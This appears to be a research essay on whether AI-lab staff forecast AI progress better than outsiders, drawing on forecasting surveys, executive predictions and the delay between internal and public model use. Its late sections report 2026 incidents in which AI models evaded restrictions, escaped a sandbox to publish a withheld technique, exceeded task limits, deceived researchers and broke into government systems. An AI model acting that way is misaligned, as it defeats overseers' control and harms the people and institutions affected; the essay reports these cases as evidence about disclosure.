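A more recent forecast was also too low, and the model that exceeded it was nearly ready for release when experts made the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure around the start of 2026, scoring 33% on problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute says the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher.

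According to a note below the institute's post, the section had 15 problems, and the top four models had each solved one when the panel received the question. The highest public score was therefore about 7%. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two solved problems, but GPT-5.2 solved five.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. During the first three weeks of the survey, the model existed but the public couldn't use it. If OpenAI had already tried the benchmark, the result existed when those respondents made their forecasts. During the last ten days, anyone with access to the model could have tested it on the 15 problems. The institute dates the 33% score to after the survey closed, so even late respondents probably had no published figure.

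But in the public results, the four models had not all solved the same problem, and together they had solved three, or 20%. Forecasters could reasonably have expected a single model to solve all three by the end of 2026. A forecast of 20% would have reduced the shortfall by nearly a third.

Luck also matters on such a small test, because the record is the highest of many scores and may be a lucky one. A model with a 2 in 15 chance of solving each problem will solve five or more about 4% of the time. If ten such models take the test independently, the chance that at least one will solve five or more is about a third. Real models tend to succeed on the same problems, which makes a lucky record less likely, but the best of many scores will still usually be higher than a typical one.

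The forecast for 2030 is harder to defend. The median expert expected the record to rise by only about three problems in the four years after 2026. Learning about GPT-5.2 would have raised the starting point, but it wouldn't have given anyone a reason to expect such slow progress afterwards. Opinions varied a lot, though, and a quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

### Whether an early direction was worth a large update

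The dating test may be too strict for the Olympiad. According to McGrew and Brown, OpenAI had been working on reasoning since 2021, so an employee in 2022 might have had good reason to expect gold by 2025, even without a result to cite.

The superforecasters' 2.3% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 42. To move from there to an even chance, an insider would need evidence 42 times as probable if AI was going to win gold by 2025 as if it wasn't. Knowing that OpenAI had a serious programme on reasoning is probably not that strong. Even if such a programme was certain to exist in the cases where AI would win gold, it would have to exist in fewer than 2.4% of the cases where it wouldn't, and labs work seriously on many things that fail or take longer than planned. Part of this evidence was also already public, because OpenAI had published its work on verifiers for mathematics in 2021.

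A ratio of 3 is more plausible. It would be correct if, for example, the programme existed in 90% of the cases that ended in gold and 30% of those that didn't. That ratio would raise the superforecasters' probability from 2.3% to about 7%, and the experts' from 8.6% to 22%.

Differences in how people read mostly public evidence affected forecasts of Olympiad gold more than knowing OpenAI's research direction plausibly would have. The experts' odds were four times the superforecasters'. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who doesn't work at a frontier lab, had put the chance at 16% or more by April 2022, before Minerva, in the discussion behind *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. His odds were about eight times the superforecasters'. Some of the tournament's experts worked at research labs and may have heard about unpublished work, and Yudkowsky tends to expect fast progress in general.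 Still, his forecast suggests that an outsider could reach much higher odds by reading the public record differently.

Insiders' doubts support a modest ratio. If the OpenAI researcher who declined Brown's bet could reasonably put the chance of gold below one third in May 2025, knowing the company's direction in 2022 could hardly have justified a much higher estimate.

The objection is stronger for MATH in 2024, where the forecasts were less extreme. With the same ratio of 3, learning of OpenAI's direction would raise the experts' probability from 21.4% to about 45%, but the superforecasters' only from 9.3% to about 24%, which is close to the experts' original forecast.

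## How lab staff's own forecasts compare with those of outsiders

Knowing that OpenAI was working on reasoning would probably not have changed a careful forecast much in 2022. But lab staff also see test scores, training runs and launch plans. If this private information matters much, their forecasts should differ from outsiders' and be more accurate. The advantage should be largest for forecasts a few months ahead, because the labs already have the results that will decide many of those questions.

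If insiders and outsiders both weigh their evidence correctly, then by the law of total variance, the average squared difference between their forecasts equals the amount by which insiders' expected squared error is lower than outsiders'.

If outsiders typically miss a benchmark score by 20 points, and insiders' forecasts typically differ from the outsiders' by 5 points, then the insiders' information removes about 6% of the squared error (25/400). The two groups' forecasts would have to differ by about 14 points for that information to remove half of it.

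Lab staff should sometimes forecast less progress than outsiders do, because they know about failures as well as successes. If they always forecast more, one side is biased, and we can tell which only by comparing the forecasts with the outcomes.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The broadest comparison of professions comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose time-horizon forecasts for 2026 already look low. LEAP began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years, with new questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

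Most of the industry group didn't work at frontier labs. Twenty of the 76 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chip company. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) counts another 21 who worked for other leading AI developers or heavily funded AI companies, or had contributed to a top language model. The organisers found the other 35 through publications, referrals and similar routes.

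After three rounds of questions, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, compared the four professions with each other. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The institute considered this close to what chance would produce, and concluded that the professions largely expect the same future.

That conclusion is reasonable but a little too strong. The 408 comparisons cover 68 forecasts, each compared across the six possible pairs of four groups. Chance alone should produce about 20 significant differences, and the institute's post reports 32. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce 32 or more only about 1% of the time. The true probability is higher by an unknown amount, because the same people answer every question and each group appears in three of the six pairs. The post doesn't break the 32 down by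 pair, so the excess could come from any group. If it all came from industry, about 22 of the 204 comparisons involving industry would be significant, or 11%.

Averaging over such a mixed group could also hide a real difference between lab staff and everyone else. Suppose the 20 people at the five leading companies gave probabilities 15 percentage points higher than everyone else's, while the other 56 industry experts agreed with the rest of the panel. The industry average would then be only 4 points higher. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, comparing the industry group with the computer scientists would detect that difference about 16% of the time, while comparing the 20 people directly with the other 319 would detect it about 74% of the time. Even 74% may be too high, since the panel disagreed widely on some questions. When asked for the chance that AI will substantially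 help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous unsolved maths problems) by 2040, a quarter of the experts said at least 81% and a quarter said 30% or less.

The main published forecasts are also for dates too far ahead to be a good test of secret knowledge. With a ten-month lead, lab staff in June 2025 would already have seen about 15% of the results that will appear between then and the end of 2030, and about 5% of those that will appear by the end of 2040. They might know a lot about the models due that autumn and still have to guess about 2030, as outsiders do.

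Accuracy scores for each group would be more useful than the forecasts themselves. Some of the panel's questions resolved at the end of 2025, and the institute said it would use them to compare the accuracy of different kinds of experts, but it doesn't appear to have published the comparison yet. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall in the 2022 tournament, though the published scores don't separate lab employees from other experts.

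In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17.

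The superforecasters' estimates had risen to roughly where the experts' had been nine months earlier. This would make sense if the experts knew something in 2025 that the superforecasters learned later from public releases. But the experts also raised their estimates, so they too had learned something new. Few of the experts work at frontier labs, so they may simply have been following published AI research more closely.

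### Employees of AI companies

Karger and colleagues surveyed AI company employees, economists, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents estimated the probabilities of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the "moderate" scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days. In the "rapid" scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days.

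The final sample included only 27 employees. The researchers invited 454 people at the developers of leading language models and 1,755 at heavily funded AI companies. Thirty people, under 2% of those invited, completed the survey, and some of them may work at firms that only build products on other companies' models. The survey took about eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. People busy with an important training run may have been especially unlikely to take part.

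In most of the results, the researchers combined the 27 employees with 25 policy researchers under the name "AI experts":

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| Average chance of slow progress | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Yearly growth of the US economy, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
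| Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Yearly growth, 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

(The growth figures are medians.)

The groups differed by at most 5.5 percentage points on the chance of rapid progress, with the public giving the highest probability. The differences within each group were larger. Among the AI experts, a quarter put the chance at 5% or less and a quarter put it at 20% or more.

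If the policy researchers gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, as the economists did, the employees must have averaged about 18%. Even if every policy researcher had said 0%, which is very unlikely, the employees would have averaged 31%. So the typical employee in this sample can't have thought rapid progress by 2030 was more likely than not, although a few may have.

The AI experts' forecasts of economic growth differed from those of the economists and superforecasters only in the long run. The groups agreed about the years to 2030, where private information ought to help most. The largest difference was for 2045–2049 in a scenario with rapid AI progress. A lab's unpublished results would be of little use there, because respondents were asked to assume that AI had already become extremely capable and were disagreeing about how an economy would respond.

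Knowing in advance how fast AI would progress would improve these growth forecasts only slightly. Karger and colleagues fitted a distribution to each person's answers and split the total variance into parts. Differences between the rapid scenario and the other two accounted for 6% of the variance in the AI experts' forecasts of growth to 2030, and 5% in the economists'. By the AI experts' own estimates, then, learning for certain whether progress would be rapid would reduce their expected squared error by only about 6%. The analysis combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so knowing which of the three would happen might help somewhat more.

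The LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The AI experts, again from industry or policy, gave rapid progress a median probability of 23%, compared with 20% for economists and 15% for both computer scientists and superforecasters. That is a slightly clearer sign of optimism among people close to the industry. But if progress was rapid, the computer scientists expected faster economic growth than the AI experts did, with a median of 5% a year to 2030 compared with 4%.

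Each scenario probability is the chance people gave that a panel of experts would later choose that scenario as the best match for the state of AI. Questions of this kind are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its launch report after a reader found an error in how it had framed one such question, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### What executives predicted

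The heads of AI companies have publicly predicted much faster progress than the typical panelist. The Forecasting Research Institute collected several of their statements. The table adds one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about computer code:

| Executive | Date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI is increasingly likely to exceed any single human's intelligence | End of 2025 | Wrong |
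| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI will be better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | Not yet due |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI will probably arrive during Donald Trump's term | January 2029 | Not yet due |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong for software as a whole |
| Dario Amodei | May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | May 2030 | Not yet due |
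| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Something like AGI in perhaps five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Not yet due |

Only two of the six deadlines have passed. Musk's forecast was wrong by a wide margin. Even in April 2026, the best published result on METR's software tasks was an 80% success rate on those that take an expert an hour and a half. But Musk gave no probability, so one miss isn't enough to tell whether he was overconfident.

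Amodei made the forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, on 10 March 2025. He added that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year. The following month, the chief executives of Microsoft and Google said AI was writing very roughly 30% of the code at their own companies, so that share would have had to triple by September to match the forecast. Across the industry, it almost certainly didn't. In October Amodei said the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, which is a much narrower claim and is his judgment of his own forecast.

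Inside knowledge may even have contributed to this miss. Anthropic's engineers had been using Claude Code for months when Amodei spoke, so he could see how quickly programming was changing at his own company. Other companies had older software, stricter rules and less enthusiasm for the tools. People who know very well what a model can do may generalise too readily from its first users.

In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had advanced more slowly than he had expected. The admission is more credible than most executive statements because it did not help sell Meta's AI. It also means that someone with inside knowledge of one of the world's largest AI programmes had overestimated how fast agents would advance.

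Lab staff have also underestimated their own models. Some OpenAI employees thought ChatGPT might seem boring, and two months before an OpenAI model achieved Olympiad gold, one of the company's researchers put the chance of that at less than one in three. These employees knew more about OpenAI's models than almost any outsider, but they misjudged what users would like or how quickly a colleague's method would improve.

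One insider forecast, OpenAI's revenue projection for 2025, was clearly more accurate than the outsiders' forecasts. It implied that OpenAI alone would end the year above the *AI 2025* survey's median forecast for three companies combined. The survey's background notes included the projection, so the outsiders had seen it or could have, but they gave it too little weight.

### Motive and selection

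Lab executives have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, because it helps them raise money, recruit researchers and persuade customers not to wait. Outsiders should therefore discount their bold public forecasts, but not ignore them. Forecasts are more informative when they go against the company's interests, or when they include a number and an early deadline.

Ordinary employees have weaker incentives to exaggerate, especially in a survey that doesn't publish their names, but they often own shares in their employers. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are also more likely to join a frontier lab than people who expect slow progress, so lab staff might give higher forecasts even if they had never seen an unpublished result. Working with colleagues who share that expectation may strengthen it.

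Surveys can also hide the value of private information. Staff who know most about an unreleased model may decline to answer for fear of breaching confidentiality, or may deliberately give an ordinary answer. The 27 employees in Karger and colleagues' sample could therefore make forecasts similar to outsiders' even if the best-informed researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic don't.

Tracking the same people's forecasts as they join and leave labs would help to separate these effects. Noam Brown, for example, thought AGI was far away in late 2021, and became much more confident about reasoning after he joined OpenAI and saw its results. He gained that confidence after he was hired, so it can't be why OpenAI hired him. But he is one person, and he gave this account after the method had worked. A researcher would need dated forecasts from many people, including some whose projects failed.

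### The Federal Reserve and the intelligence agencies

Economists have tested the value of inside information on a much longer series of forecasts. Staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, forecast inflation and growth before each meeting at which officials set interest rates. The bank keeps these forecasts secret for about five years. Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, compared them with private forecasts from the same period, using data up to 1991. In simplified form, they estimated the equation

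actual inflation = a + b × Fed forecast + c × private forecast + error

b was close to 1 and c was close to 0, so someone who had both forecasts would have done best to rely almost entirely on the Fed's. If the staff had known nothing that private forecasters didn't, b should have been near 0, because adding the Fed's forecast would not have improved on the private one.

Romer and Romer thought a likely explanation for the Fed's advantage was that it put far more resources into forecasting than even the largest private firms did. If so, much of the advantage came from better use of public information rather than from secret data. Comparing lab staff with casual survey respondents could be misleading in the same way, because people who work on AI all day also read more of what is public.

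The Fed's advantage later shrank. D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, found that from 1992 to 2001 the Fed forecast better only on inflation, and only over a very short horizon. This is what one would expect if the staff's remaining advantage came from seeing current conditions slightly earlier or more clearly.

The evidence from intelligence agencies is less favourable to insiders. During the forecasting tournament that produced the first superforecasters, US intelligence analysts traded on an internal prediction market covering some of the same questions. The analysts could use classified information that the tournament's volunteers didn't have. In 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the best volunteers had done about 30% better than the analysts. People have often repeated this as proof that superforecasters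 beat analysts with access to secrets.

Leech and Yagudin (2022) argue in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* that the claim that the volunteers beat the analysts by 30% misdescribes the evidence. The study usually cited for it compared the analysts' prediction market with the volunteer project's best method of combining forecasts, which gave some people more weight than others. The analysts' market seems to have had little trading, which makes prices less accurate. When the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. Much of the 30% difference therefore seems to reflect a better way of combining forecasts rather than better forecasters.

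Under the corrected interpretation, access to classified information still gave the analysts no clear advantage. The information may have had little relevance to the questions, the market may have had too little trading for prices to reflect it well, or the analysts with the most relevant information may not have traded.

Lab staff are better placed than either group to forecast results for their own models, because they may already have seen them. The Fed's economists could not look up next quarter's inflation, and the analysts could not look up the result of a foreign election. But a researcher at OpenAI who had seen o3's FrontierMath score before 20 December 2024 could have forecast the announcement almost perfectly. The same researcher would have had to rely mostly on public information and rumour to answer a question about a Google model.

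## How long the labs' lead is in 2026

An unpublished result gives lab staff an advantage only until the company discloses it. OpenAI took about seven months to do so with GPT-4 and ten with o1. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed some of their strongest models within days or weeks of starting to use them internally, but the public has often waited much longer for access.

### The crystal-ball estimate

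In May 2026, Buck tried to estimate how much a person learns by working at a lab. He imagined choosing between a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with all its private information, and a crystal ball that would show him everything he was going to know n months later, including rumours. Buck and Anders report that he would find the two equally useful if n were about 2.5, though he isn't very sure of this. Lab staff he asked gave a similar median, but he doesn't say how many he asked, and he would like somebody to run a proper survey.

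Buck ranked what lab staff know by how much it would help him make AI go well, not just by how much it would improve a forecast. He put first how their company trains its models to behave safely and handles the problems that come up, followed by early knowledge of what models can do, and then new algorithms. Someone forecasting benchmark scores would care mainly about the last two. Some lab employees told Buck that their private information had moderately changed their view of the risks, while others said it hadn't made much difference.

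The 2.5 months also doesn't measure the average delay before labs publish, which could be longer or shorter. It could be longer because the crystal ball covers every lab, while a job covers mainly one. If that lab produces a third of the news Buck cares about, and all of it comes out eventually, seeing its news 7.5 months early would be worth as much as seeing every lab's news 2.5 months early. The delay could be shorter because employees also learn things that their lab never publishes, which the crystal ball wouldn't show him.

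If the labs' lead were 2.5 months, staff would already have about 21% of the results relevant to a one-year forecast, compared with 83% if the lead were ten months, as it was for o1. A survey respondent with no friends at the labs would presumably learn more from working at one than Buck would.

Buck's estimate is low because he doesn't think the companies have much private information that matters for safety. He thinks staff now learn what new models can do only a little before outsiders do, largely because competition pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them. He also notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, aren't far behind the labs' best models, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. If the labs had many powerful secret methods, the gap should be wider. But he acknowledges that open-weight developers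 probably train their models partly on the output of closed ones, so their methods may be further behind than their models' scores suggest.

### What the critics add

Commenters on Buck and Anders raised several objections. The most important is that reading a lab's results teaches a person less than running experiments there. One commenter compared this to the difference in reinforcement learning between a model learning from its own attempts and learning from a record of another's. An employee who doubts a result can change one thing and run the test again, or ask the person who ran it.

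In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei describes his work on deep research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He had made many design decisions on instinct, so he later spent a month testing them one at a time, which he says taught him what type of reinforcement learning works well. Few outsiders could have run those tests, though Wei was drawing a lesson about life, not comparing labs with outsiders. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* lists stronger models, more computing power and better experimental infrastructure among the advantages of a lab job, separately from information.

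This objection matters because some forecasting questions concern things that nobody has measured. When experts predicted how soon an AI would match a top team of virologists, no document at OpenAI contained the answer. But an employee with access to o3 could have given it the test questions and obtained the AI's score, which is half of the comparison. The counterfactual used so far, in which a forecaster receives the lab's existing results, therefore understates what a well-placed employee could find out.

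Not every lab employee is well informed. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on whether to join a lab, predicts that companies will reserve key information for senior researchers and restrict access further as the stakes rise. One of Buck's commenters thought working at a lab can make people less informed, because employees who believe their company has the secret to some ability may ignore outside research on it.

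Another commenter pointed out that people inside a lab work on an idea for years before anyone knows whether it will succeed, and considered that work much better evidence than Twitter posts. McGrew's account of OpenAI's reasoning research fits this description. But the commenter added that some of these ideas never work and that labs neglect others that prove important, so knowing a lab's early research direction justifies only a modest change in a forecast.

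Commenters also disputed the argument from open-weight models. One had the impression that many trade secrets pass between labs without reaching the public, but couldn't explain why open models were so close. Another said they weren't close, except in coding and computer use, and suspected their developers of letting benchmark questions into the training data. If so, the small gap in scores is poor evidence that the labs have few secrets. The small gap could also mean that the labs are ahead mostly because they have more computing power, as one reader believed. Outsiders can estimate computing power from spending and data centres much more easily than they can guess a secret method.

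### Hidden bad news

Buck's example of a hidden disappointment is multi-step reinforcement learning, in which a model takes a long series of actions, such as searching, editing files and running code, before receiving a reward. After o1, an outsider could reasonably have hoped that scaling this up would produce another large jump. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff learned early that it wouldn't. He mentions a scenario by Josh Clymer, another AI safety researcher, that partly depends on large gains from such training.

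People who answered the *AI 2025* survey after o3 overestimated FrontierMath scores, perhaps partly because they didn't know this. That explanation is uncertain because Buck doesn't say when OpenAI's staff found out, and he presents their lead as his impression.

### Models used inside the labs first

Four cases from 2026 show how far the date of disclosure can be from the date of access:

| Model | Internal use | First disclosure | Outside access |
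|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | 7 April, after a leak | Selected partners only |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Start not disclosed | About May | None announced by 20 July |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By 1 September | 8 September | Not released by 6 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Start not disclosed | Late September | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |

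Anthropic has given the clearest dates. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos, staff saw early signs during training that the model would be very capable. They spent 24 hours checking its behaviour before letting colleagues use an early version widely on 24 February. Anthropic published its test results six weeks later, on 7 April. An accidental data leak had exposed the model's existence nine days earlier, according to *Claude Mythos*, a developer's blog post (alexcloudstar, 2026). Anthropic decided against a general release, largely because of the model's hacking abilities, and instead gave access to partners who maintain important software.

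Anthropic found that Mythos had improved by more than its earlier trend predicted. An outsider who extended the published trend in March would have forecast too little, so the six weeks of secrecy mattered in this case. Anthropic's finding had been public for 13 days when the LEAP panel began forecasting time horizons on 20 April. Panelists couldn't yet have seen METR's measurement of about three hours, but they could have read that Mythos was far ahead of earlier models. They may therefore have started too low partly because they missed public information.

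The public learned of the second model around May, when OpenAI announced that the unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, reports that the model kept looking for ways around restrictions when staff used it for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and then restored limited use.

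In one of these incidents, the model gave outsiders an unpublished technique. OpenAI had told it to post its results from a public training contest only on the company's internal chat. After an hour, it found a hole in its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and submitted the new training technique to the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited the technique, including one produced by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

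OpenAI disclosed the mathematics model much faster. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account. On 1 September, its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They had already noticed a step change in an internal model's performance, so they set the model to work on all the open problems. Four days later it produced a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down, which OpenAI published on 8 September. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI had only begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, while the stronger model was working on the proof (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

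Willison connects the rumours to Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. The two had made a breakthrough on a related problem in August, and a dispute over credit followed. OpenAI responded to the rumours the same day, whereas rival labs did little when they heard about Q* in 2023. Trying an existing model on a problem takes far fewer resources than copying an unknown training method.

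If mathematicians accept the proof, the model did in 2026 what a quarter of LEAP's experts had given at most a 30% chance of happening by 2040. Private information can't explain those low estimates, because the experts gave them in 2025 and the model was still in training in September 2026.

On 6 October, OpenAI published hundreds more results and wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working to release the model responsibly. It isn't clear whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, is the same model. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it mainly as a tool for professional work. If it is the same model, the public got access 11 weeks after OpenAI's staff noticed the step change.

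OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal. The company cancelled the launch after internal tests showed that the model exceeded the limits of its tasks and tried to deceive researchers. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Someone who knew only how capable GPT-6.1 was and bet on an October release would have lost money.

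These cases support Buck's view that labs now disclose capabilities sooner than they did with o1. But they include only models that the companies have disclosed, so the table would omit anything a lab has been hiding for a year.

The labs have also been slower to share some kinds of news than others. OpenAI took three days to publish the Navier–Stokes proof, but after announcing the Erdős result it took about two months to describe the same model's unwanted behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports that Australian authorities criticised the company for telling them almost three months late that an agent had broken into government systems in June. Such incidents are embarrassing, but they also show what a model can do, so delays in reporting them can hide evidence of progress.

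### What shortens the lead and what lengthens it

Competition should shorten the lead. Buck doubts that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4, and the company replaced GPT-6 Astra after less than three. Rivals may also reach similar results independently. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a claim that Anthropic's Claude helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. If the proof is correct, OpenAI was probably not far ahead in mathematics.

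Companies sometimes disclose a model early to inform the public. The website Human Progress reproduces OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to tell the world about the pace of progress and what to expect from coming models. Announcing a famous proof is also good publicity.

Outside evaluators see a model before the public does, but they don't shorten the labs' lead over forecasters until they publish their results. METR tested Mythos in March and published the model's time horizon in May. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some evaluators say that labs now give them days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share one connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the labs, which don't have to give them access.

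The law has so far added little that forecasters can use. California's SB 53 requires companies to report every three months on the risks from models they use internally, but the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Even if the office published them immediately, forecasters would wait an average of six weeks for a report on a model that came into use at a random time, which is as long as Anthropic took to disclose Mythos. Mandatory reports would help more with models that a lab did not want to disclose.

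AI-assisted research could make the lead much longer. Delaney and Acharya argue that a company with a model that speeds up its own research has a strong incentive not to sell that help to competitors. Buck expects a company confident of its lead to feel less pressure to release models, and thinks gossip might stop getting out too. As progress speeds up, outsiders also miss more of it during the same delay. If research went twice as fast, a 2.5-month lead would contain as much progress as five months do now.

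Anthropic has begun publishing a measure of this trend. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Outsiders can learn something about the company's internal work from this figure, but it also suggests that Anthropic has a growing incentive to keep its best models to itself.

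When a lab restricts a release, outsiders can read claims about the model that they can't check. Products that combine a model with a lot of other software are also hard to check, because users can't easily tell what the model itself is doing. Safety problems can lengthen or shorten the labs' lead. They delayed the successor to GPT-6 Astra, so customers waited longer. But they also led OpenAI to pause training of its most capable systems, according to Bloomberg, which gave the public time to catch up. OpenAI resumed training only recently, after cutting off the models' internet access.

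### Which disclosures help a forecaster

Scores on familiar benchmarks help forecasters most, even when nobody outside the lab can use the model. Suppose a benchmark's record has been rising by two points a month, and a lab reveals a model that is already ten points above the trend. A forecaster who expected a rise of 24 points over the next year could add ten and forecast a rise of 34. It is harder to judge whether progress will also be faster from then on. Respondents who had seen o3's FrontierMath score assumed that it would be, and their forecasts were about ten points too high.

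Vague claims help forecasters less than specific ones. When OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, it called the model a "step-function improvement on many benchmarks" and said training was still under way. A forecaster should then raise their estimates for mathematics and assign more probability to very high scores, but can't tell how large the improvement was or which other benchmarks it affected.

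A list of successes is much more useful when the lab also reports how many problems it tried. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematical problems and published 372 groups of results, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. That is about 9 groups for every 100 problems, a rough starting point for guessing how the model would do on others. It isn't a success rate, because OpenAI chose the problems and some of the groups contain only partial progress.

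Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI didn't release its prompts or the computing time for each problem. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks people should treat the claim that a single agent solved problems in one go as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. A computer-checked proof can show that a result is correct, but not how much help the model had in finding it.

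Dates of first internal use would also help. With enough of them, forecasters could estimate how long labs usually use a model before disclosing it, and so how far to lower their estimate of what a lab is hiding when it has announced nothing. Anthropic gave such a date for Mythos. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on internal deployment, but the company hasn't said when staff began using its long-horizon model or GPT-6.1 Astra.

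Revenue forecasters may soon have better data. In mid-November, Anthropic was days away from listing its shares, and listed companies in the US have to publish quarterly accounts. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027. If both companies had published regular accounts, the *AI 2025* respondents would not have started from an outdated figure.
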